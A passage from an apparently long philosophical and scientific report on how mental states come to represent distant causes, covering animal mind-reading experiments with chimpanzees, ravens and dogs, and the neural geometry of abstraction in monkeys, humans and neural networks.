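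He also mentions that a person who hears with only one ear can follow a conversation or describe a trumpet solo perfectly well. If Lloyd counted that ear's many nerve cells as separate channels, they would converge on the eardrum, and his account would imply that the person hears an eardrum instead of a trumpet. This is less of a problem for Dretske, since one ear can pick up many different signs of a trumpet. The dominoes are not a problem for him either, because they do not have the function of detecting anything.

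Aizawa's remaining point is that reliability can increase without more channels, since Squint's ancestors could have evolved one better sensor instead of a second one. How the inputs combine also matters. Squint needs both signals, Dretske's rat needs only one, and the pooling learner's median in effect followed the majority. Suppose each sensor detects a snake 90 per cent of the time when there is one and gives a false alarm 10 per cent of the time when there is none, with independent errors.

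| Rule for producing the state | Snake present | No snake | No snake, one sensor stuck on "snake" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 90% | 10% | 100% |
| Either of two | 99% | 19% | 100% |
| Both of two | 81% | 1% | 10% |
| At least two of three | 97% | 3% | 19% |

Under Dretske's either-of-two rule, a single sensor stuck on makes the state useless. A rat with a permanent rattling in its ears would be in R all day. So R can be about the snake in Dretske's sense and still fail to follow the snake when one measurement goes wrong, whereas an abstraction in the strict sense must keep following it. Squint avoids this fault, but one dead sensor would stop r from occurring at all.

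### How far out, and which property

Neander's solution to the distality problem needs only one route. According to Garson's summary, she holds that the image carries information about the worm but not the reverse, and that when two candidate contents are related in this way, the content is the one that the other carries information about. Mutual information is symmetric, so the asymmetry has to come from the direction of causation. The rule does give "worm" as the content, but Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, objects that Neander adds the rule specifically to make contents distal.

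Neander's rule also picks out a more distant cause than she wants. Peter Schulte (2018) imagined an insect that turns red whenever it has eaten potassium. Toads need potassium, so they have evolved to snap at these insects only when the insects are red. The red colour carries information about the potassium, so by Neander's rule the toad's state means "potassium-rich snack". But she holds that perceptual states are about visible properties of objects, such as being small, elongated and moving lengthways, not hidden ones.

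Garson replies that this example mixes up two questions. The first, which is the distality problem, is which link in the causal chain the state is about, the insect or its image. The second is which property the state attributes to the insect, being red or being rich in potassium. People who disagree about whether the toad's cells mean "worm", "edible snack" or "small elongated moving object" already agree that the cells are about the thing on the ground and not the retina.

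The distinction is useful, but the questions are not completely separate, because here one property causes the other. Suppose the toad could also smell the potassium, whatever colour the insect was. The red colour would lie on only one of the two routes, and we could exclude it by the same argument that excluded the snake's image. Seeing the insect with two eyes would not exclude the colour, because both of those routes pass through it.

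Schulte's own account starts from perceptual constancies, which Tyler Burge had brought to philosophers' attention. A constancy mechanism keeps a perceptual state the same while the stimulus at the senses changes a great deal. White paper looks white in sunshine and in a dim room. For size, the calculation is roughly

width ≈ distance × angle,

with the angle in radians. A tennis ball about 6.7 centimetres wide takes up two degrees of the visual field at 1.9 metres and one degree at 3.8 metres. A ball twice as wide, at 3.8 metres, takes up two degrees again. A state that follows the width has to stay the same when the first ball moves away and change when the bigger ball replaces it, so it cannot be following the image. It needs some evidence about distance as well. This differs from the case of the kangaroo rat, which can do without either of its signs.

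The state could still be about a disjunction, such as a long list of image sizes and locations. Schulte therefore adds a naturalness condition, which says that the state is about the least disjunctive of its normal causes. When several causes are equally natural, an immediacy condition selects the nearest, which gives "red" for the insect.

Garson accepts that naturalness gives the right answer but considers it ad hoc, whereas Dretske's reply relied on a fact about animals that learn. He also complains that Schulte's argument for constancies is really Dretske's argument for many routes in general, restricted to a single sense without explanation. Schulte could answer that he only meant to explain perception, and Garson grants this but prefers the more general theory. But Schulte's theory covers more in one respect, because it applies to a toad that never learns a new sign.

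### What explains success

For simple systems like the frog's, Shea starts with a task that the animal reliably performs and that explains why its behaviour persists, such as catching flies. He then looks for the correlation that most directly explains the animal's success. A certain state in the frog correlates with a pattern of light and shadow on the retina, and also with a fly at a particular place. The frog shoots its tongue to that place and catches the fly. The retinal pattern helps to explain the catch only because it correlates with the fly, so the state is about the fly, even if the state correlates more closely with the pattern.

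The same reasoning rules out the candidates that the two-route argument left over. Activity at the merging point in the kangaroo rat's brain, or the egg the snake came from, explains the rat's escape only through its connection to the snake. On this reasoning, the state of Stich's rat would presumably be about food being available. Shea also has a reason for something like Schulte's naturalness condition, because long disjunctions usually make poor explanations. If a frog's ancestors lived on three species of fly, "fly" explains their success better than a list of the three.

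"Fly" and "flying nutritious object" explain the frog's success about equally well, and Shea accepts that the states of such a simple animal may not distinguish them. Neander would object that frogs cannot tell flies from other small dark moving things, so their states cannot be about flies in particular. Shea replies that Neander's view makes failure hard to explain. If a toad moved to a place full of inedible black specks, a state that meant "small dark moving thing" would be true every time, but the toad would still go hungry.

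Shea's most telling example is a rainforest frog that spawns in small pools. Nearly all of these pools are inside pitcher plants, and the frog finds them by the plants' look, smell and usual locations. The frog therefore has three routes to the same state, and all three depend on the plant. Applying the one-factor model's method to these three signs would also identify the plant. But Shea concludes that the frog's state is about the water, because the frog's success depends on the water and a pool somewhere else would do just as well.

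Suppose all three signs lead the frog to a dry plant. According to Shea, the frog's state is false, while by the two-route argument it is true. Shea's answer seems better because it explains why frogs seek out these plants. But it also means that a state can be about one thing and follow another. The frog's state may follow the plant whichever sign reveals it, which would make it an abstraction of the plant. With respect to the water, it is closer to a single-measurement feature, because the plant is its only measurement of the water.

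### What a second route is evidence for

If Shea is right, a state can be about something distant even when only one route leads to that state. The bacterium's state would be about safe water, and the copying learner's state could be about the room's temperature. Those who side with Dretske on simple organisms will say such states have no definite content. The state is not clearly about the sensor on either view, so the lack of a second route does not show that a representation is only about its measurement.

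Having several routes to a state isn't enough to make it about the distant cause either. The dominoes have several routes but don't represent anything, and the spawning frog has three routes that lead back to the wrong thing.

Many routes to one state are still good evidence that the state is about the distant cause. A snake's image, rattle and smell have almost nothing physical in common, and it would be hard to explain why a rat connects all three to the same response unless their shared cause mattered to the rat. Similar routes, such as two eyes that see the same red insect, are weaker evidence, as they are with instruments. The evidence is stronger when the animal has learned some of the routes.

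Better evidence would come from a sign that stops being reliable. Suppose someone plays recorded rattles near a kangaroo rat for weeks, and no snake appears. If R were just about "image or rattle", the rat would have no reason to change. If the rat stops reacting to rattles but still flees from the sight and smell of snakes, then a sign's connection to R depends on whether the sign occurs with snakes.

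## Hidden variables in animal minds

The kangaroo rat's state R has several causes but only one effect, flight. Many inner states have several causes and several effects, and psychologists used this to argue for hidden states in animals well before philosophers discussed kangaroo rats and rattlesnakes. The standard example is thirst, which the American psychologist Neal Miller analysed in 1959.

### Nine links or six

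A rat that has gone hours without water, eaten dry food or been injected with salt will press a bar faster to get water. It will also drink more and tolerate more bitter quinine in its water. Explaining this takes nine links if each of the three causes acts separately on each of the three behaviours, but only six if they all act through one state, thirst, with three links going in and three coming out. Psychologists call such a state an intervening variable, but in MacCorquodale and Meehl's terms it is a hypothetical construct, because the psychologists mean something inside the rat and not just shorthand for the links.

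Linking m causes directly to n behaviours takes m × n links, while linking them through a single state takes m + n. With two of each, both totals are 4, and with ten of each they are 100 and 20. Having fewer links simplifies the scientist's diagram, but it doesn't show that the state exists, because the rat's brain may not need to minimise connections. The simpler diagram also contains an extra unobserved variable. Buckner (2014), in *The Semantic Problem(s) with Research on Animal Mind-Reading*, points out that "parsimony" covers several standards, such as having few free parameters or few hidden variables, and that these can favour different theories.

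A single thirst state implies constraints that nine separate links do not. Suppose that 12 hours without water and a certain dose of salt each make a rat press the bar ten times a minute. If both act only through thirst, they make the rat equally thirsty, so it should also drink the same amount in each case and stop drinking at the same concentration of quinine. If each behaviour increases linearly with thirst, the ratio between any two causes' effects must be the same for every behaviour, which is the same kind of constraint as Spearman's tetrads.

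Different measures of hunger do not always agree. In 1950, Miller, Bailey and Stevenson damaged part of the hypothalamus in rats. The rats ate more than normal rats when food was freely available, but they worked less hard for it and tolerated less quinine in it. A single level of hunger cannot be both higher and lower than normal, so at least two inner states must affect how rats eat.

Even a perfect match could come from nine links if natural selection had adjusted each of them to the body's need for water. A new behaviour would be a better test. Suppose someone trains a rat to turn left for water, always after hours without any, and later gives it salt instead of withholding water. If thirst is one state, the rat should turn left straight away. A rat with separate links would have no link from salt to turning left.

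Success would still not show whether the common state tracks the shortage of water in the rat's body or only the dryness of its mouth, since all three causes might dry the mouth. An experimenter could find out by wetting the mouth without letting any water reach the stomach. In research on whether animals understand one another's minds, it has been much harder to tell a response to a hidden variable from a response to something observable that accompanies it.

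### What another animal sees

In 1996, the psychologist Andrew Whiten applied the idea of intervening variables to mind-reading, the ability to attribute mental states to others. A chimpanzee competing for food can observe which way a rival's head points, whether its eyes are open and whether something blocks its view. It can then grab the food, wait or go elsewhere. It might link each cue to each response separately, or it might combine the cues into one state that amounts to "she sees the food". Whiten proposed that an animal that combines the cues in this way represents a mental state. In his view, the evidence for this is that the animal behaves appropriately in new situations by combining what it learned in situations that look quite different.

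In the best-known experiment, a dominant and a subordinate chimpanzee compete for two pieces of food. Both can see one piece, but only the subordinate can see the other. As *Vicarious representation* recounts, the subordinate strongly prefers the piece the dominant cannot see, and later researchers replicated the result with further controls.

In *Chimpanzee minds*, Povinelli and Vonk (2003) argued that explaining such behaviour through mental-state concepts gains nothing. Derek Penn and Daniel Povinelli developed the objection in 2007. If the subordinate thinks that the dominant sees the food, it must base this on something observable, such as an unobstructed line from the dominant's eyes to the food. But the subordinate could learn directly that dominants go for food at the end of such a line. This explanation predicts the same choice with one fewer step. It still allows an intervening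 variable, because "unobstructed line of gaze" already combines the direction of the eyes with the positions of the barriers.

The philosopher Robert Lurz shares this worry and designed an experiment to get around it. A subordinate chimpanzee learns that a dominant one takes yellow bananas and ignores orange fakes. It learns separately that a red transparent barrier makes yellow toys look orange. It then finds a yellow banana that the dominant can see only through the red barrier. Lurz argued that if the subordinate takes the banana, it must understand that the banana looks orange to the dominant. Buckner replies that the subordinate could instead have learned that a yellow object behind a red barrier prompts the same actions as an orange object in the open. It could then expect the dominant to ignore the banana without considering how the banana looks to the dominant.

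Buckner does not conclude from this objection that chimpanzees are only reading behaviour, because he thinks it would work against any concept. People recognise cows by their looks, moos and smell, so a horse in a good cow costume, with recorded moos and some manure, would fool them. A sceptic could then say that people represent only this combination of signs. This is the distality problem again, and anyone who thinks that people can represent cows needs a theory of content to solve it.

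Buckner's own solution extends Dretske's argument about animals that learn new signs. To decide what an animal represents, he looks less at the signs it currently uses than at the direction in which it revises them when they lead it into error. A subordinate chimpanzee has reason to care about a dominant's line of gaze only because it gets beaten when the dominant sees it take the food. So if it keeps improving its signs, they should get better at indicating what the dominant sees. Buckner accepts that this argument doesn't work everywhere. Chimpanzees choose stones for cracking nuts partly by weight, but the effort of lifting a stone also matters to them in its own right, so their state could be about effort rather than weight.

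This is a good argument about what the chimpanzee's state is for. But as with Shea's spawning frog, a state can be about one thing and follow another. We need experiments to find out whether the chimpanzee's state follows sight when sight and gaze differ, and Buckner suggests several. In one, chimpanzees would meet a blind competitor whose gaze is harmless. In another, they would view an enclosure from two places, with the barriers visible only from the first and the food only from the second, and would have to combine the two views to work out which food is safe.

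### Goggles, blindfolds and barriers

In 1998, the psychologist Cecilia Heyes proposed a way to remove the behavioural cues, as Lonardo, Putnik and colleagues (2024) describe in *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers*. An animal tries on two pairs of goggles that look the same except for their colour, and finds that it can see through only one pair. It then meets someone wearing one of the pairs. Nothing in the wearer's eyes or posture reveals whether the wearer can see, so the animal has only its own experience to go by.

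In 2008, Meltzoff and Brooks gave 18-month-old children either an ordinary blindfold or a trick one that looked opaque but let them see. When a blindfolded adult later turned towards a toy, the children who had worn the trick blindfold followed the adult's "gaze" more often. In similar tests, chimpanzees did not beg more from a person whose visor they knew to be see-through, or follow that person's gaze more. But when Karg and colleagues let chimpanzees steal food in 2015, the animals preferred the piece behind a screen that they knew to be opaque from the experimenter's side.

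Kano, Krupenye and colleagues (2019), in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action*, combined the method with a false-belief test in 29 chimpanzees, 14 bonobos and 4 orangutans. Each ape first spent about five minutes with a cloth barrier while an experimenter moved food and objects behind it. The cloth was see-through at close range for 24 of the apes and opaque for the other 23, but the two cloths looked the same from a distance.

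All the apes then watched the same video. A person in an ape costume hides an object in one of two boxes while a man watches. The man goes behind the barrier, and the person in the costume moves the object to the second box and then takes it away. When the man comes back, he reaches between the boxes for six seconds. If the apes thought he could not see through the cloth, they should have expected him to try the first box.

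For each ape, the researchers took the time it looked at the first box, subtracted the time it looked at the second and divided the difference by the total. This score was higher in the opaque group than in the see-through group (p = 0.033). The opaque group favoured the first box, while the see-through group showed no clear preference. The evidence is not strong, because 17 of the 47 apes looked at neither box during the reach and so had no score, and the two groups did not differ in which box they looked at first.

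Attempts to replicate the human tests on which the video was modelled have had mixed results. In one version, the actor sees the object move to the second box but misses its removal, so he should search the second box. In the other, which Kano and colleagues used, he misses both the move and the removal, so he should search the first box. Researchers have mostly replicated the results of the first version with human adults and infants, but not those of the second. People may have looked at the object's last location, which is the right answer only in the first version. This habit would have led the apes to look at the wrong box, so it doesn't explain their result. An earlier study by Senju and colleagues, in which infants wore trick or opaque blindfolds, used the first version. The habit could have helped those infants succeed, but by itself it wouldn't explain why the two groups behaved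 differently.

Lonardo and colleagues tested 92 pet dogs in two experiments, and the dogs did not show in either that they knew a person could see through a transparent screen but not an opaque one. In the first, 32 dogs explored two tunnels, one with a transparent screen and one with an opaque screen. They remembered which was which, and when they wanted to watch an experimenter who was out of sight, 23 went first to the tunnel with the transparent screen. Yet when she looked down one of the tunnels at a bucket, they followed her gaze equally often whichever screen was in the way. In the second, the other 60 dogs could steal two pieces of food that she had forbidden. They were slower to steal when she was hiding in the room than when she had left it, but they did not prefer the piece behind the opaque screen. They may have lacked a reason to choose carefully, because nobody stopped them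 from eating both pieces.

### Ravens and a peephole

Ravens hide food and steal one another's stores. When another raven is watching, they finish hiding food sooner and return less often to improve the hiding place. *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors* (Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner, 2016) used these habits to test whether ravens would act as if watched when no other raven was in view.

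The researchers put ten ravens, one at a time, in a room next to another that held a competitor. The birds could see each other when the window between the rooms was open, but could only hear each other when it was covered. The researchers then taught each raven to look through a two-centimetre peephole in the window's cover. An experimenter on the other side hid a piece of cheese while the raven watched, then let the raven in to find it. One raven was afraid of the peepholes and dropped out.

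In the test, the window was covered, one peephole was open and the next room was empty. A hidden loudspeaker played a competitor's calls and wingbeats. The ravens had never seen another raven at a peephole, so they could not have learned from experience how ravens behave there. All nine finished hiding their food faster than when both peepholes were closed, and as a group they returned less often to improve their stores.

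Two results limit the conclusion. The researchers found no significant difference between the peephole and open-window conditions, but with nine birds this is weak evidence that the ravens treated them alike. The p-value for the time taken to hide food was 0.08 after correction for multiple comparisons and would have been about 0.03 without it. The ravens also did not reliably hide food in the parts of the room that were invisible from the peephole. On average they hid 2.78 items out of its view and 1.78 within it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

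An intervening variable other than "seen" might also produce such behaviour. In *Corvid Re-Caching without 'Theory of Mind'*, van der Vaart and colleagues (2012) modelled birds that hide their food again after a competitor has watched them, using stress as the common state. Bugnyar and colleagues reply that stress should make watched ravens hide more food and return to it more often, but the ravens returned less often.

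### Sight or an unobstructed line

Povinelli and his colleagues think that the ape and raven experiments both still have the flaw they were designed to remove. In *Deconstructing the Raven's Theory of Mind*, Kuznar, Pavlic and colleagues (2020) compare the raven to a gazelle that hears a tiger in a thicket and knows where it is without seeing it. The raven can likewise infer from the calls that a competitor is next door, and from the open peephole that an unobstructed line could run from the competitor to the food. It then needs only a rule about such lines. They argue that an animal that represents seeing must also keep track of these lines, but that keeping track of them doesn't require representing seeing.

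Henley and Povinelli (2020), in *Seeing Through &lt;seeing through&gt;*, make the same argument about the apes. They imagine an empty frame in place of the cloth, turned edge-on so the ape can't see that it is empty. An ape that remembered the frame was empty would know that nothing lay between the man and the objects beyond it, and would not need a concept of seeing.

The comparison with an empty frame is incomplete, because a hand can pass through an empty frame but not through cloth. "Unobstructed" therefore has to mean unobstructed to sight. Kano and colleagues, following Meltzoff and Brooks, call what the apes learned a psychological affordance, because a barrier is see-through only for an animal with eyes. This makes the two explanations more alike, but they still differ, because an animal could sort barriers by whether they block sight without having any notion that others see.

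The experiments count against the simpler explanation that the animal responds only to gaze cues or applies a rule it learned by watching others at that barrier. To test whether the animal tracks sight or only an unobstructed line to the object, experimenters need cases where the two differ, as the temperature and the reading did when the sensor broke. They could use a mirror, which lets someone see an object without a straight line to it, or a blind competitor, who can't see the object even when nothing is in the way. Lurz and colleagues used mirrors in 2018 with chimpanzees that gestured to humans, and Kano and colleagues count the result as evidence against the line-of-sight explanation.

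### When one cue is enough

The philosopher Kim Sterelny, in *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003), distinguishes detection systems from robust tracking. The distinction does not depend on settling what a state is about. A detection system responds to a feature of the environment through a single cue. Robust tracking uses several cues for the same feature, so the animal can still respond correctly when one of them is misleading. In this report's terms, a detection system has a single-measurement feature, and robust tracking comes close to abstraction in the strict sense.

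Many animals do well with detection. A cockroach runs from the puff of air that a striking toad pushes ahead of it. The puff is a reliable sign, the cockroach has no time to check it, and running needlessly does little harm. Detection can also go badly wrong. Ants of some species recognise their dead by a chemical, oleic acid. If someone dabs the acid on a live ant, its nestmates carry the ant to the refuse pile even as it struggles.

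Sterelny calls an environment transparent when the features that matter to an animal have simple and reliable cues. Natural selection has little reason to add a second cue there, because each one takes time, energy and nerve tissue. The extra cue pays only if

fall in error rate × cost of an error > cost of the extra cue.

Robust tracking is therefore more likely to evolve where single cues are unreliable and mistakes are harmful. Sterelny stresses that other animals often make cues unreliable. Prey hide, predators stalk and mimics copy signals, and others can gain by faking any cue that an animal depends on. Unlike a thermometer, a signal between competitors can become less reliable because an animal relies on it.

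He also distinguishes the number of cues that lead to a state from the number of behaviours it can guide. He reserves "decoupled representation" for states that track something in the world without being tied to any particular behaviour. An animal could track something robustly, using many cues, without having this flexibility in behaviour.

His account predicts robust tracking in environments like that of ravens that steal from each other, since a thief does best if the owner doesn't notice it watching. But even an animal from such an environment may not use every cue in an experiment. Karg's chimpanzees ignored what they knew about a see-through mask when following someone's gaze, but used the same kind of knowledge when they could steal food.

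## Abstraction as a geometry of neural activity

Behavioural experiments can show which cues an animal responds to, but not how its brain stores what it has inferred. To study this, neuroscientists record from many neurons at once and examine how the patterns of activity are arranged. They look especially for an abstract geometry, in which each variable has its own direction in the activity, which stays the same whatever the values of the other variables.

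### A square and a tetrahedron

Suppose a researcher shows an animal red and blue triangles and circles while recording from three neurons. Neuron 1 responds to shape and neuron 2 to colour. Neuron 3 comes in two versions, one that ignores the stimuli and one that responds to particular combinations of shape and colour. The firing rates, in spikes per second, are:

| Stimulus | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3, first version | Neuron 3, second version |
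|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red triangle | 15 | 15 | 10 | 15 |
| Red circle | 5 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Blue triangle | 15 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Blue circle | 5 | 5 | 10 | 15 |

If we treat the three rates as coordinates, each stimulus is a point in space. With the first version of neuron 3, the four points are the corners of a square. With the second, they are the corners of a regular tetrahedron, where every point is equally far from the other three.

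A decoder can read the shape from either arrangement by checking neuron 1. In the square, changing the stimulus from a circle to a triangle adds 10 spikes to neuron 1 and changes nothing else, whatever the colour. In the tetrahedron, the same change also adds 10 spikes to neuron 3 for red stimuli and removes 10 for blue ones.

The parallelism score is the cosine of the angle between these two steps. If u is the step from circle to triangle,

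parallelism = (u_red · u_blue) / (|u_red| × |u_blue|).

In the square, both steps are (10, 0, 0) and the score is 1. In the tetrahedron, they are (10, 0, 10) and (10, 0, −10), which are at right angles, so the score is 0. If neuron 3 varied only half as much, between 7.5 and 12.5, the score would be (100 − 25)/125 = 0.6. With more than two variables there are more steps to compare, and Wang, Johnston and Fusi (2026) average the cosine over all pairs. Their paper, *A mathematical theory for understanding when abstract representations emerge in neural networks*, also proves that training on suitable tasks produces this geometry.

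Another measure is cross-condition generalisation. The researcher fits a decoder for shape using only the red stimuli, then tests it on the blue ones. In the tetrahedron, the decoder learns to add the activity of neurons 1 and 3, because the sum is 30 for red triangles and 10 for red circles. But the sum is 20 for both blue stimuli, so the decoder can't distinguish them. In the square, it learns to use neuron 1 alone, which works just as well for the blue stimuli.

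Real firing rates are noisy. If each neuron's rate varies independently with a standard deviation of 5, the decoder makes these errors:

| Arrangement | Parallelism | Errors on red stimuli | Errors on blue stimuli |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 1 | 16% | 16% |
| Neuron 3 at half strength | 0.6 | 13% | 25% |
| Tetrahedron | 0 | 8% | 50% |

With the tetrahedron, the decoder makes the fewest errors on the colour it was trained on and the most on the new colour. High decoding accuracy is therefore not evidence of an abstract geometry.

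The tetrahedron also has an advantage, because its third neuron lets a weighted sum separate red triangles and blue circles from the other two stimuli, which is impossible in the square. An animal that had to press a button for just those two stimuli would need something like neuron 3. The half-strength arrangement allows both kinds of reading if the noise is low enough.

### Hidden contexts in monkeys and people

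*The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (Bernardi, Benna and colleagues, 2020) reports the best-known recordings. Two monkeys learned whether to release a button or keep holding it after each of four images. In a second context, the correct action for every image was reversed. The context switched without warning every 50 to 70 trials. After a switch, the monkeys usually got the first image wrong, but then performed above chance on images they had not yet seen since the switch. They were inferring the context, which is a latent variable because no single image, action or reward reveals it.

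The researchers recorded 1,378 neurons, 629 in the hippocampus and the rest in the dorsolateral prefrontal and anterior cingulate parts of the prefrontal cortex. Context, action and reward combined to make eight conditions, which can be divided into two groups of four in 35 ways. Each division is a variable that a decoder might read. Just before an image appeared, decoders could read most of the 35 variables in all three areas, but few of the decoders generalised to new conditions. Those that did included the decoders for context and the previous trial's reward in all three areas, and for the previous action in the prefrontal areas only.

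Few of these neurons responded to only one variable, unlike neurons 1 and 2 in the example. But if we rotate the square so that every neuron responds to both shape and colour, its sides are still parallel and a decoder generalises just as well.

After the image appeared, a decoder could still read the context from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex with about 90 per cent accuracy, but it generalised no better than chance. The neural activity now encoded the context in a different arrangement. At this stage the monkey has to combine the context with the image to choose an action, which may require an arrangement like the tetrahedron. Bernardi and colleagues suggest this explanation but did not have enough data to test it.

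When the monkeys made mistakes, cross-condition generalisation for context was lower by about 0.11 in the hippocampus and 0.07 in each prefrontal area. Ordinary decoding accuracy also fell, by 0.05 to 0.07, but not significantly, and the uncertainty in those figures was about three times as large. The results are therefore only weak evidence that the arrangement of neural activity matters more for behaviour than the amount of information.

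In 2024, Hristos Courellis and colleagues published a human version of the experiment with 17 epilepsy patients, who already had electrodes in their brains to locate the source of their seizures. The patients learned by trial and error whether to press left or right for each picture, and then the correct button switched for all of them. The Zuckerman Institute's *Scientists Capture Clearest Glimpse of How Brain Cells Embody Thought* describes how some patients could infer from a few errors that the rule had changed for every picture. The team recorded more than 3,000 neurons in six brain areas and found an abstract geometry for context only in the hippocampus, and only when the patients succeeded at inference. Patients who learned the rules from verbal instructions developed a similar geometry.

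The monkeys had this geometry in the prefrontal cortex as well. This difference from the patients might be due to the monkeys' extensive practice on the task, which the patients lacked, or to species. The team's account, *The shape of our thoughts*, reports that the patients who could infer the context differed from those who could not, both in having a neural representation of it and in how that representation was arranged. The human results therefore don't separate the effect of the geometry from the effect of having the information.

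To separate them, we need to change the geometry and see whether behaviour changes. Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, tried this with a text version of the task that used nonsense words instead of pictures. Without further training, the open models they tested inferred the context in 16.2 per cent of sessions. This rose to 43.2 per cent after they trained the models with a penalty for directions that were not parallel across conditions, without training them to predict the text of the task. This is the most direct evidence that the geometry helps with inference. But to compute the penalty, they had to sort the trials by hidden context, so the training may also have taught the models something about which trials belonged together.

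### What sets the parallelism during training

Yang and colleagues worked out how parallel the directions become in a simple network that learns from examples. Their method divides activity into a part that depends on shape alone, a part that depends on colour alone and a part that depends on the combination. In the example, neurons 1, 2 and 3 carry one part each. The strength of a part is the square of how much the activity varies with it. If ν is the strength of the combination part divided by the strength of the shape part, the parallelism score for shape is

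α = (1 − ν) / (1 + ν).

When neuron 3 varies half as much as neuron 1, ν is 0.25 and α is 0.6, as before.

The network's inputs have a ratio of this kind, νx, and so do the targets it learns to produce, νy. For a linear network with one hidden layer, Yang and colleagues prove that the score at the end of training is

α = (1 − √(νx·νy)) / (1 + √(νx·νy)).

Suppose the inputs form a tetrahedron, so νx = 1, and the targets are close to a square, with νy = 0.04. The square root is 0.2, so α is 0.8/1.2, or about 0.67, which is between the inputs' score of 0 and the targets' score of 0.92. If the targets did not depend on the combination, νy would be 0 and the network would reach a score of 1 from almost any inputs.

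The square root comes from the way the parts grow. Late in training, a part of strength λ grows at a rate proportional to

(its strength in the inputs × its strength in the targets) / λ.

Growth slows as λ increases, and λ² eventually becomes proportional to the bracketed product times the training time. The ratio of the combination part to the shape part is therefore the square root of νx·νy.

Early in training, the shape and combination parts both grow exponentially, and the shape part grows faster when νx·νy is less than 1. If the network's initial weights are very small, the shape part becomes strong while the combination part is still negligible, so α gets close to 1. As the combination part catches up, α falls towards 0.67. α stays near 1 for longer when the initial weights are smaller, and a researcher who stops training during this period could mistake a temporary geometry for the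 final one.

Adding layers brings the final score closer to that of the targets. With the same inputs and targets, the last of three hidden layers would reach about 0.84. Yang and colleagues found the same trend in small image-recognition networks, where the score increased with network depth and from layer to layer.

Most real networks also apply a nonlinear function to each neuron's input. One common choice, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero and makes the final score depend more on the inputs and less on the targets. For ReLU and one other type of function, Yang and colleagues prove that in very wide networks, applying the function never moves the score further from zero.

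They tested this on larger models by removing the nonlinear function from the block just before the activity they measured. In DINOv3, a vision model, this raised or preserved the score for shape in every layer. In Gemma 4, a language model, they measured the direction from a word in one language to its translation in another, such as "man" to "hombre". The theory explains why the score rose for all 18 sets of translations, but decoders became only about one percentage point more accurate on average.

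The theory also suggests that abstraction should increase along the brain's visual pathway. Yang and colleagues compared existing recordings from two areas of the macaque brain, V4 and the later area IT. They looked at two variables, whether a pictured object was natural and whether it had limbs. Both had higher parallelism scores in IT, and their decoders generalised better there. This agrees with the theory but is not a strong test, because neuroscientists already thought that objects are easier to decode from later visual areas.

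### The same direction for the wrong variable

The formulas apply to any two variables that affect the inputs and targets, whether or not the learner can observe them directly. The copying learner could therefore have a perfect parallelism score even though its state is wrong whenever the electronic sensor is wrong.

The geometry shows how a system stores a variable, not which variable it is. A researcher can still use cross-condition generalisation to find out, by treating the failure of an instrument as one of the conditions. Suppose a decoder learns to tell 16 degrees from 20 while all the instruments work, with a cut-off halfway between the learner's two states. The researcher then tests it with the sensor stuck:

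| Learner | State at 16 and 20, sensor working | Cut-off | State at 16 and 20, sensor stuck | Correct answers, sensor stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 15.9 and 19.9 | 17.9 | 35 and 35 | 1 of 2 |
| Pooling | 16.3 and 19.9 | 18.1 | 17 and 20.4 | 2 of 2 |

The decoder generalises for the pooling learner and performs at chance for the copying learner. It would have generalised for both if the researcher had varied only the time of day.

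Variables that a system observes directly often have a very regular geometry. In Zeng and Wang's models, the parallelism score was about 0.96 for the identity of the nonsense word, which appeared in the text, but only about 0.50 for the hidden context, even in sessions where the models made the inference. The language of a word, which Yang and colleagues studied in Gemma 4, is also a feature of the text.

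In *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position*, Chericoni, Diao and colleagues (2026) recorded 726 hippocampal neurons in 21 people who used a joystick to chase moving prey on a screen. The neurons represented the player's position and the prey's position in largely separate ways, but a decoder for one position could still decode the other. This shared format could help someone who sees another person slip on a wet floor learn which spot to avoid. However, the positions were visible on the screen rather than hidden, and they were two different variables, not two measurements of one.

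The context in Bernardi and colleagues' experiment was hidden, and their decoders generalised across images, actions and rewards. But the researchers analysed only trials that came at least five trials after a context switch, when the monkeys could already have had feedback on several images. The results therefore don't show what would happen to the monkeys' representation of context if the feedback on one image became misleading.

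### One cell for a photograph and a name

Single-cell recordings come closer to varying the measurement. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded from 993 units in eight epilepsy patients as the patients looked at pictures of people, animals, buildings and objects. Each unit was either one neuron or a few whose signals could not be separated. Of the 993 units, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 of those responded consistently to different pictures of the same thing.

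One unit responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, to a drawing of her and to pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, but not to pictures of other people in the costume. It also responded to the written words "Halle Berry". In all, eight units responded both to pictures of a person or object and to its written name. Neurons that do this are now called concept cells. A photograph and a written name look nothing alike, so a cell that responds to both can't be responding to a visual feature they share.

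Later recordings have added more routes. *An extension of the localist representation theory* quotes a report of a neuron that responded to pictures of Oprah Winfrey and to her written and spoken name, and more weakly to Whoopi Goldberg. *Pronouns reactivate conceptual representations in human hippocampal neurons* (2024) describes cells that responded to a particular noun and again to a pronoun that referred to it. This is especially good evidence against the idea that the cells respond to a fixed list of signs, because the same pronoun can refer to different people in different sentences.

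Such cells are a minority even among selective neurons. In *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, 314 units responded to exactly one picture, but only 86 also responded to the corresponding written name. The other 228 could be single-measurement features tied to sight, though some may have responded to the name too weakly for the researchers to detect.

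Concept cells are also more specialised than most of the neurons that Bernardi and colleagues recorded. Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2026) found similar specialisation in *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context*. Of the 3,109 neurons they recorded in 16 patients, 597 responded to particular pictures and 200 to the context, and the two groups were largely separate. This is like having one neuron for shape and another for colour. Such separation can produce a square, but the monkey recordings show that an abstract geometry doesn't require it.

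Establishing which variable a concept cell follows is harder. One unit recorded by Quian Quiroga and colleagues responded to all seven photographs of Jennifer Aniston alone but not to photographs of her with Brad Pitt, so it was not simply following whether she was in the picture. Another responded to the Sydney Opera House, to the words "Sydney Opera" and to the Baha'i Temple, which the patient had mistaken for the opera house. This unit was apparently following what the patient took the picture to show, and if its activity means "Sydney Opera House", it misrepresented the temple.

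The researchers showed the pictures and names one at a time. They did not test how the Halle Berry unit would respond to her photograph with another actress's name under it.

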